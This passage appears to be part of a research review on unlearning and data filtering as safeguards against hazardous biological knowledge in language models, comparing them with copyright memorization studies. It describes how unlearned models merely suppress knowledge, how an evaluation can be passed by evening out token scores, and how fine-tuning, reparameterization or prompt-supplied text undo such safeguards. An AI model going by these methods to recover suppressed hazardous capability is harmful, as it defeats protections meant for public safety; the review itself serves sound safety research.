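*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) divides unlearning methods into two families. Deletion methods change the weights to make certain answers improbable. This approach conflates forgetting those words with forgetting the knowledge, and because the training provides no replacement answer, the model often produces nonsense. Refusal methods usually leave the weights unchanged and intercept the question. They produce coherent answers but only suppress the knowledge.

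Their proposal combines the two with a measure called free energy. If *z*<sub>*v*</sub> is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token *v*, and *T* is a fixed scaling number, then

*E* = −*T* log Σ<sub>*v*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*v*</sub>/*T*</sup>

*E* is low when the model strongly favours some continuation and high when no continuation stands out. Yang and colleagues train the model until *E* is high for the unwanted material, and have it refuse questions with a high *E*. They report better average results than earlier methods on WMDP, *MUSE* and other tests. Their training goal is an improvement because it isn't tied to one particular wording. But *E* is calculated from the model's next-word scores, so a model that kept the knowledge and learned only to even out those scores would pass.

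*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a low score without removing the knowledge. The system sorts the documents to be forgotten into topics and records the internal activity each topic typically produces in the model. When a user's question resembles one of these topics, the system steers the model's activity away from the recorded pattern while the model answers. The model answers all other questions as usual.

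Turani and colleagues' system, which changes none of the model's weights, lowered Zephyr 7B's score on the cyber part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. RMU, which does change the weights, had reached 28.2% with a slightly larger loss on MMLU. Turani and colleagues say that the content stays in the model, and that anyone who has the weights or deletes the recorded patterns can recover the original model. They intend the system for companies that host their models. Even there, a question that the system fails to recognise goes to the unmodified model, and in a test with invented authors it recognised 86% of the questions it should have.

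This means that a low WMDP score after unlearning shows only that the model no longer picks the right answers on that test, not that it lacks the knowledge. A low score may still indicate missing knowledge in an unaltered model.

The same system would also appear to succeed on part of *MUSE*. On the news articles, it scored 19.9 for recitation, almost the same as the 20.8 of a model never trained on them, and its other abilities matched that model's too. But its knowledge score was 0.7, far below the other model's 33.1. *MUSE* can reveal this difference because it includes a model never trained on the articles. Without that comparison, the equivalent result on WMDP looks like a success.

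### How far the two kinds of material behave alike

A reader of the copyright papers alone could have predicted most of the problems with unlearning hazardous knowledge. The same unlearning methods hid both a novel and virology knowledge without removing either, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues, one technique recovered both. This strongly supports the view that the failures found in copyright research carry over to hazardous knowledge.

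The successes carry over much less well. A small drop in the probability of each token makes a long exact passage far less likely, but the model may still describe the passage's content nearly as well as before. This probably explains why some methods in *MUSE* almost eliminated recitation but left most of the knowledge. That result might satisfy a publisher, but it would do little to stop a model from explaining a laboratory method.

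The hazardous answers also seem to have come back more completely. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, they regained 84% to 105% of their original rating on Zephyr, while the recited text regained 52% to 93% of its original overlap. Exact wording is plausibly harder to restore than a passable answer, but the comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things and the experiments used different models. The researchers had also fine-tuned the *Harry Potter* passages into the model shortly before removing them, whereas the hazardous knowledge came from pretraining. Recently added text may be stored differently in the weights, a limitation that also applies to *MUSE*.

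Unlearning novels and unlearning hazardous knowledge both did the most harm to the model's knowledge of closely related material. Most methods in *MUSE* made the model worse at recalling a fan encyclopedia about the novels' characters. Unlearning with WMDP did the most harm to introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network administrators need.

Some of that harm may be hard to avoid. Nobody can supply every document that teaches a dangerous skill, so Li and colleagues wanted a method that would generalize from a sample of papers to the whole subject. That generalization is probably also why the model got worse at introductory virology.

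## Whether tests of recovery measure the right thing

Most of the evidence that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it comes from test scores that rose again after researchers made further small changes to the model. A score can recover because the weights still held the knowledge, but it can also rise because the test is easy to pass by luck, the question contains part of the answer, or the extra training restored a damaged model's general abilities. Copyright researchers have dealt with these possibilities for longer, and in 2026 they publicly disputed how much of 81 books three well-known models could reproduce from memory.

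### Why 50 tokens

A model that has never seen a novel can still guess many of its words. Suppose it gets each token right 70% of the time, which is generous. It would complete a five-word phrase (about seven tokens) once in 12 attempts, ten tokens once in 35, and 50 tokens once in 56 million. In 100 attempts at the five-word phrase, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. This is why researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to call it extraction.

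*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* measured how much the result depends on the length of the text the model must reproduce. The test used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. Another 5,000 passages, from entries dated after the model's training ended, served as a negative control. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. The control passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, against 0.04% of the controls. That 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

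The paper also turns the comparison into a formal test. The researchers score a passage by how probable the model finds it, then score *N* control passages in the same way. If *m* of the controls score at least as high as the passage, then

*f* = (1 + *m*) / (*N* + 1)

If the model had never seen the passage, the chance of getting an *f* this low would be at most *f*. With 999 controls that all score lower, *f* is 1 in 1,000. With *N* controls, *f* can't go below 1/(*N* + 1), so a researcher who wants a very low false-positive rate needs many controls.

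The controls also have to resemble the passages being tested, and good ones can be hard to find. For a book, the best control is usually a newer book by the same author, but newer books can quote older ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove those passages. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so anyone testing his Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other writers' mysteries as controls and make a more modest claim.

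A control can also catch a prompt that would produce the text even if the model hadn't memorized it. Asking a chatbot to repeat a line is an obvious example. A less obvious one is the method in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, which counts a quotation as memorized if a prompt shorter than the quotation can produce it. This method worked on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but success with this method doesn't show that it did.

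### A dispute about 81 books

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They gave each model a summary of a passage and asked it 100 times to write the passage. A book's coverage was the share of its words that the model reproduced in at least one run of five or more words, excluding phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the summary.

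Cooper, who also led the work on the Wikipedia passages, published a detailed objection in September, mainly arguing that five-word matches are far too short, especially when the measure pools them from 100 attempts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although the model never wrote more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was asked for. Gemini's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* was 40.5%, but its longest run was 19 words.

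Cooper also argued that the summaries could leak the text. Suppose a novel contains the words "After the storm Ruth climbed to the old lighthouse", and the summary includes "Ruth leaves the harbour after the storm and climbs slowly up to the old lighthouse". A competent model might well produce the novel's nine words by rephrasing the summary. But the summary and the novel share no run of more than four words, so the precaution against leaks removes nothing, and all nine words count as memorized.

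The natural check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The conference abstract describes the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4% afterward, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper pointed out that if 19.4% coverage counts as nearly a fifth of a book in every other test, it can't count as almost nothing in a control.

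The current version of the paper doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but it answers part of it. It breaks the coverage down by the length of the matching run:

| Length of run | Share of covered text, models fine-tuned on a different author | Share of covered text, models fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
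| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| *Average coverage of a book* | *48.5%* | *35.2%* |

The usual minimum of 37 words falls within the range in the third row, so between 5.6% and 11.7% of the covered text meets the minimum in the first group, and between 1.7% and 3.5% in the second. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives very roughly 3% to 6% of a typical book in the first group and about 1% in the second.

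Coverage of some books was far above average. Runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Such runs from Gemini covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*.

The current version also has two controls for chance. Average coverage was 0.9% when Liu and colleagues compared books directly with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared books with what the fine-tuned models had written about unrelated books. The averages support their conclusion that the main results are well above chance. But 11.1% is nearly a third of the average for models fine-tuned on the same author, and it is higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o averaged before fine-tuning when given summaries of the right books. Some of the increase after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from the models writing more like novelists.

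Neither control accounts for leaked wording, because a summary of one book can't reveal the wording of another. Liu and colleagues separately checked whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches, and found almost no relationship across 73,170 cases. This is reassuring about the long matches but has little bearing on the short ones, because they recorded only the longest match for each passage. They also found that the three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which they interpret as a sign of shared training data. It may be, but all three models worked from the same summaries, so leaks would also make their outputs overlap.

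These objections don't explain the long runs. The longest has more than 460 words, which neither luck nor a summary could plausibly account for, and Cooper accepts that leaks don't explain runs of that kind. Many of the longer runs, including 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, also came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so the prompt can't easily have supplied them.

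A test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, supports the same conclusion. Coverage was 92% in the raw model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after Meta trained it to act as an assistant, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. False positives might account for most of the lowest figures, but not for changes that large.

Fine-tuning therefore recovers long passages from some books, as earlier sections assumed. But we can't take the 85–90% figure as the share of a book that a model has memorized until someone has run the same procedure on books that weren't in the model's training data.

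### One letter out of four

An answer on WMDP is one letter out of four, an extremely short match by the standards of that dispute. A guess would be right a quarter of the time, so a single correct answer is almost no evidence of knowledge, and the test has to rely on the total over many questions.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its accuracy *a* is

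*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

which gives

*k* = (4*a* − 1)/3

| Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 30% | about 7% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | about 33% |
| 64% | 52% |
| 75% | about 67% |

Raw scores therefore understate how much unlearning changes. RMU cut Zephyr 7B's biology score by about half, from about 64% to 31%, but it cut the estimated share of known answers from 52% to 8%. Raw scores also understate small recoveries. A rise in score from 30% to 40% roughly triples the estimated share.

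Chance adds some uncertainty. With *n* questions, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

A score of 30% on the 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way. The true accuracy could be from 27.5% to 32.5%, and the share of known answers from about 3% to 10%. A model that guessed every answer would usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so a score of 27% is no evidence that any of the knowledge remains.

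The margin of error is much wider for small question sets. It is about eight points on the 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept private, so a difference of several points between the private and public scores could go unnoticed.

More questions would reduce this kind of error, but they wouldn't help if the model isn't guessing at random. A model that could rule out one wrong option every time, and knew nothing else, would score 33%, and the formula would put its knowledge at 11% of the answers. If it could rule out two, it would score 50%, and the formula would put its knowledge at a third. Ruling out a wrong option helps a student in an exam much more than it helps someone planning an attack, who doesn't have a list of four options with the right one on it.

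### Right answers without the knowledge

Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, explains that the standard way to find these questions is to show a model the options without the question. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might work out that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes real knowledge. The toolkit therefore asks models to guess both the answer and the missing question, and flags an item only if they get the answer right and the question wrong.

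There are signs of shortcuts in WMDP too. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) investigated why its method had held up poorly on the cyber questions by looking at which answers came back during attempts to undo the unlearning. Among the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, the correct answer was the longest of the four 52% of the time. Among the other seven, it was the longest 14% of the time. If length had nothing to do with it, both figures should be around 25%. Twenty-eight questions are very few, and the paper looked for a pattern after the results were known, so this is only a hint that some "recovered" answers come from a model that has gone back to preferring the most detailed option.

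For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI made two stricter test sets from the WMDP biology questions. The first is still multiple-choice but is meant to be harder to answer by shortcuts. The second contains only questions that an AI model judged to make sense without their answer options, and the model being tested cannot compare the options.

The two sets rank the same safeguards differently. On the multiple-choice set, the best results came from circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up. Without the options, data filtering did best, with scores no better than chance. Interfering with the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but had no such effect when the options were hidden. EleutherAI suspects that the interference had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice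 questions. That is a guess, but it fits the results better than the idea that the models had recovered the knowledge, which should have raised their scores on both sets.

A small 2026 analysis of unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B examined the models' explanations as well as their scores. After an intervention meant to restore the biology knowledge, scores rose well above chance in several versions. The researcher then asked two of the versions to explain their answers to questions they had started to get right. Only 40% of the explanations from one version and 47% from the other supported the answer. Most of the rest contradicted the answer or made no sense.

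Even on questions that the two versions had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations held up, so the lower rate for recovered answers doesn't mean that more than half of the recovery was false. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases, so unlearning seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain anything in this area. The fairest comparison is between 40–47% for recovered answers and 60–63% for answers that were never lost, which suggests that recovered answers are somewhat less solid. The samples were small, and a sensible explanation doesn't prove that a model has useful knowledge.

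Other versions in the same analysis show that the biology score can be misleading by itself. One rose from 26.6% to 56.4% on the biology questions while still writing gibberish on every subject. Another gained 28 points after further training on material unrelated to biology, but it also gained 30 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Unlearning had broken that model, and the extra training partly repaired it. A tester who looked only at the biology score would have reported a large recovery of hazardous knowledge.

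### A control for knowledge with no fixed wording

The direct equivalent of a newer book would be a set of questions about discoveries made after the model was trained. These would help find shortcuts, because a model that does well on them without understanding the subject must be using some trick. But a strong model might also work out a new result from older science. A copyright researcher would treat that as a false positive, since the model can't have memorized something it never saw, whereas someone worried about attacks would want the test to detect that ability.

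The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model helps people do something dangerous, the control is a group of people without the model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a few people with models succeeded, but so did about as many people without them. Without that control group, the few successes among people with models might have looked like dangerous assistance.

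To show that unlearning left knowledge in a model's weights, researchers need a control that measures how much the recovery procedure adds by itself. The best candidate is a second model that is as similar as possible but was never trained on the hazardous material. Both models go through the same procedure and take the same test. For example, the unlearned model's score might rise from 27% to 55%, while the control's rises from 27% to 40%. The procedure would then probably have produced 13 of the unlearned model's 28 points of improvement even if no knowledge remained, by teaching it something new or making it better at the test. The other 15 points are evidence that the unlearned model still held some of the knowledge.

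Cooper considers changing the model a weaker control for books than changing the text, and hard to arrange for leading models. For hazardous knowledge, it seems the better choice. Nobody can write a second set of questions exactly as difficult, guessable and close to ordinary coursework as the first. With a second model, the questions stay the same, so their flaws affect both scores. The comparison also doesn't depend on wording, so researchers can use multiple-choice questions, written explanations or practical problems, as long as both models get the same ones.

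A few suitable pairs of models already exist. *MUSE* includes them for news articles and novels, and EleutherAI has published models of the same design and size, trained on the same amount of text, with and without the biology material it filtered out. These models are small, though, and EleutherAI trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, which by the guessing formula means it knew about a third of the answers. No company has published a version of a leading model trained without hazardous material.

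Even a close pair of models won't match perfectly. EleutherAI's stronger filter dropped more than 8% of the training documents, and some of those must have been harmless biology. A model without that background may learn more slowly from the recovery procedure, which would make the unlearned model seem to have kept more than it did. If some hazardous documents got through the filter, the effect is the opposite, because the control model knows a little of the hazardous material and the gap between the two models shrinks. The quotations from "The Raven" caused the same problem for books, and there too they made the estimate conservative.

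The shortage of controls is harder to fix. A researcher can collect thousands of Wikipedia passages in an afternoon, but here every control is a separately trained model. With two controls, the lowest possible value of *f* is one in three. Researchers can still measure the gap between two particular models precisely by asking enough questions, but they can't say how often a gap of that size would appear by chance between two training runs. In practice, they will have to rely on gaps too large to plausibly be due to chance.

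Copyright researchers would rather miss some memorization than overstate it, which makes sense when the result may end up in court. For hazardous knowledge, the worse mistake is to declare a model safe when it isn't, and a negative control doesn't prevent that. A developer who says that knowledge has been removed also needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the knowledge but trained to withhold it. If the test can't recover the knowledge from that model, a low score on the developer's own model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

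## Whether leaving material out of training keeps the ability out

Data filtering appeals to anyone who plans to publish a model's weights, because if a model is never trained on a subject, nobody has to work out whether it has hidden knowledge of it. Copyright research is somewhat encouraging, since models can't recite books they never saw. But the same may not hold for knowledge of a science, and testing whether filtering works requires training one model with the science's literature and another without it. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for EleutherAI's study *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. EleutherAI carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

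### How the filter worked

EleutherAI aimed to filter out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. It used a list of 6,178 technical terms that an AI model had picked out of papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones, such as a notice reminding people to cover their mouths when they cough.

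In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. EleutherAI preferred removing too much to removing too little. Its strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining collection and 9.4% of a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped about 5%.

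Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models got as much training text as the unfiltered one. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, and three other models could each answer about half correctly without seeing the question. The table therefore uses the two stricter test sets from the previous section. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

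| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Answer options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

How much knowledge filtering appeared to remove depended on the test. By the guessing formula from the previous section, it roughly halved the share of multiple-choice answers the model knew, from about 24% to between 12% and 14%. With the options hidden, both filtered models scored within the margin of error of chance, so they showed no detectable knowledge.

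The second reading seems only slightly closer to the truth, because ordinary biology is enough to rule out some wrong options. EleutherAI also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to exams. Extra practice on unrelated multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so the gap remained.

These results also give a rough baseline, which the unlearning studies lacked, for how a model without the hazardous literature should score. On the full set of biology questions, the two filtered models scored 40% and 41%, while larger models scored only 31% to 34% after RMU. The models differ too much for a firm conclusion, and some sensitive documents surely got through the filter. Still, the gap fits the suspicion that unlearning partly trains a model to fail the test.

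Filtering did little harm to general ability. The model trained with the strong filter scored less than two points lower on MMLU, and the one trained with the weak filter had a higher average across tests, mainly because of one test that asks for the last word of a passage. There is less evidence about the harmless science closest to the filtered material. EleutherAI's separate check on ordinary biology covered school and college courses but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. As with unlearning, a small drop in the MMLU average could hide a large drop in virology.

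### Ten thousand steps of further training

EleutherAI then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about it. The models learned some of the material but still performed worse on it than the unfiltered model. Filtering withstood this further training far better than safeguards added after the initial training, which in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

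A second experiment gives some of the clearest evidence in the field on the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. EleutherAI trained the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles their internal activity, quickly regained their scores, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unrelated text can't teach virology, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along, while the filtered models showed no sign of having any to recover.

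EleutherAI calls 10,000 steps a modest amount in absolute terms, and the run took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Anyone able to do 100 steps could probably do thousands. EleutherAI puts more hope in the difficulty of assembling good training text. WMDP and its collections were expensive to make even without really dangerous material, which would take rarer expertise to write or select. This is plausible, but EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody understands how the effort spent on such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it.

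The team also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, to misinform the models rather than just leave them ignorant. This didn't help, and models trained on the false documents often did better on the biology test than models whose data had only been filtered. EleutherAI suspects that text resembling biology taught the models to spot likely answers, which is another reason to distrust small changes in these scores.

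### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, EleutherAI had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly closed this gap, because it interferes with the subject whether the information comes from training or from the prompt. The models then failed questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence that EleutherAI tested, alone or in combination, withstood further training followed by a prompt containing the relevant passage.

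The questions were easy by design, so the experiment shows only that a filtered model can find an answer on a page, not that it could read twenty conflicting papers and decide which method would work. A model with no background in a field might do that poorly, even if it reasons well. But today's models understand text much better than EleutherAI's, and they can search for the papers themselves.

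EleutherAI suggests that a company hosting its own model could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model for everybody and connecting it to a database of dual-use research only when a trusted user asks. A developer that publishes the weights can't control what people put in the prompt.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without text that a classifier had marked as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisier.

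Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. The description is fair, but the change is small, since the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from about 12% to about 8%. They left the question of whether the reduction survives further training for later work.

The researchers tried six ways of spotting harmful documents. In a test on AI-written documents, the most accurate was a large model given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained without a filter. Real web pages probably differ from the AI-written test documents, and "harmful" may be hard to define well, whereas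 a copyright filter can work from the owner's list of titles.

Anthropic later decided that filtering was the wrong main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse there, said that removing only the most directly relevant text had fairly small effects. He said that removing more had mixed results, and that making it work would probably have meant cutting so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account left out most of the details needed to judge it, such as how careful the filter was and whether harmless biology had replaced what it removed. He also pointed out that few users need specialist knowledge, so a company could give the general public a filtered model and give registered biologists a second version trained on the missing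 material.

Wei and EleutherAI both make reasonable points. Wei's account is the only one from a company building leading models, but it includes no numbers, while EleutherAI published numbers only for small models.

O'Brien once contrasted the positive findings with what he called OpenAI's negative results, without saying which results he meant. He may have been thinking of gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's documentation, quoted by Fortune, says the models' training data was filtered for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But EleutherAI noted at the time that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged its success. Without a comparison between filtered and unfiltered models, OpenAI's description of its filtering isn't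 evidence that the method works or that it fails.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can remove one sentence on food poisoning from a long article about growing vegetables indoors only by discarding the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the relevant words. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to keep biology intact. In one version, the model could read the flagged words but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

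For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering words removed less knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The largest models trained with word filtering scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly lower in biology than before filtering, with no visible loss elsewhere. They produced a lot of nonsense when asked about common health problems, including an explanation that a red eye is caused by factors such as a red eye.

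In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model trained with words blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure looks like an extrapolation, since the computing power used to train their models varied only by a factor of about 100, but the gap between the two methods is too large for that to matter much.

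The effect of filtering also grew with the size of the model. If bigger models fill in whatever a filter removes, the effect should have shrunk. But 1.8 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and these models could barely reason. Wei's remarks about Anthropic's experience suggest that narrow filtering does little in far more capable models.

Their results on further training are less encouraging than EleutherAI's. They measured how much medical text each of the largest models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model with words blanked out needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, but the model with whole documents removed, as in EleutherAI's study, needed only 1.5 times as much. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different subjects, model sizes and measures. But EleutherAI's advantage of more than tenfold was over other safeguards,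 and it may not be typical of document filtering.

After refusal training, the model with blanked-out words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. Filtering might have been expected to make refusals harder to control, since a model has to recognise a topic in order to refuse it, but Rathi and Radford think the model had learned to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have it discuss one and refuse the other. The model with whole documents removed from its training data did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

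Filtering works better for some things than for others. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained with several safety measures, including a filter for harmful content. EleutherAI tested some of these models and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. If so, a dangerous ability that rests mostly on general skill would also be hard to filter out.

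### Does ignorance make a model slow to learn?

*Deep Ignorance* rests partly on the idea that a model without hazardous knowledge will take a long time to acquire it. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that such a model won't necessarily take long to acquire it.

One of their examples is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*. It multiplies its input *x* by both, so its output is *abx*, and the right answer is *x*. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the output is always 0, and an observer can't learn the right answer from it. The output is also always 0 if both weights are 0, so no test of the outputs could distinguish the two models.

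Before training, the two models perform equally badly. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would improve the output. In the first model, raising *a* helps because *b* is 1, and a single step can bring *a* to 1 and make every answer right. In the second model, changing either weight alone has no effect because the other is 0, so training leaves both at 0.

The same thing can happen without any zeros. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) have the same product, so they give the same outputs. For a small training step, the change in the output is proportional to

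*a*² + *b*²

which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. The second model therefore starts learning about eight times as fast, although it knows exactly as much. Real language models also contain weights that can change together without affecting any answer. Researchers call such a rewriting a reparameterization. If a guarantee of slow learning depends only on what the model knows, it has to hold for every equivalent form, so it can be no stronger than the form that learns fastest.

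Rosati and colleagues define what the model knows in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much information one thing gives about another. If the removed documents had no influence on training, the weights contain no information about that particular collection. But the model may still learn much of the subject from the remaining documents, which is a mathematical version of the second position's point about inference.

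They also show the reverse, that a model can keep all the information about a document and hardly show it. Suppose one training example leaves a trace in a weight, and each later step on other material shrinks the trace by a fraction *η*. After *m* such steps, what remains is

(1 − *η*)<sup>*m*</sup>

of the original. This soon becomes too small to affect the model's behaviour, but it never reaches zero, and in their simple model the sign of the weight still gives the answer away. In experiments with a small language model, relearning tended to take longer when the material had come earlier in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues had similarly found that models could forget text that appeared only early on.

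### The test on EleutherAI's own models

Rosati and colleagues then took EleutherAI's unfiltered model and its strongly filtered one, made a copy of each in an equivalent form, and trained all four models on WMDP biology questions. They held out 100 questions for testing. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Version | Questions used in training | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
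| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model took longer than either filtered version to reach 60% on those questions, and it finished below both on the held-out questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance EleutherAI reported is an artifact of the form in which the models were stored.

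The results don't fully support that conclusion. On held-out questions, which measure knowledge better than questions the model has practised, the faster filtered model closed about 60% of the gap and was still six points behind. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is about ten points, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because it did not include a faster version of the unfiltered model.

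The test used the original multiple-choice questions, so training on some of them could teach a model to favour long options as well as teaching it biology. The experiment also lasted fewer than 300 steps, compared with EleutherAI's 10,000 steps on scientific text, so it provides little evidence about the effects of longer training.

The slowed unfiltered model is also an odd example of resistance, because it already had the knowledge that the filtered model lacked, so an attacker wouldn't need to retrain it. In EleutherAI's tests, the original unfiltered model answered 53% of the full set correctly before any further training, and rewriting it changed none of its answers. The slowed model's final score of 42.7% therefore looks more like damage than slow learning, although the two studies may have scored answers differently.

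Even so, a developer who measures how long a filtered model resists one kind of training can't attribute the result to the model's ignorance alone, since in theory an equivalent copy could learn faster. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously call this a limit on guarantees and say that filtering may still be useful.

In a smaller experiment, they trained a small language model to recognise certain kinds of news story, then tried to erase the skill. The model took about 250 steps to relearn it. A copy that had never been taught the skill needed only 75 steps, while a model with no pretraining still hadn't learned it after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect, because the copy that was never taught the skill was also much worse at other kinds of news. Still, it illustrates that general pretraining makes new subjects easy to learn, and a filter that preserves general ability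 also preserves this ease of learning.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien revised his view in the fall of 2026, for reasons that don't depend on reparameterization. He wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can still train the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. Both weaknesses are in the 2025 paper, but he regretted its emphasis, which he thought was too optimistic. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, when the goal should be a model that can neither learn the dangerous subject nor reason about it when someone supplies it.

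O'Brien also withdrew an argument about uplift. According to a footnote in the 2025 version of EleutherAI's paper, an attacker who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. O'Brien had thought much the same about attackers who already had the material to retrain a model. He now says he was thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, and he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

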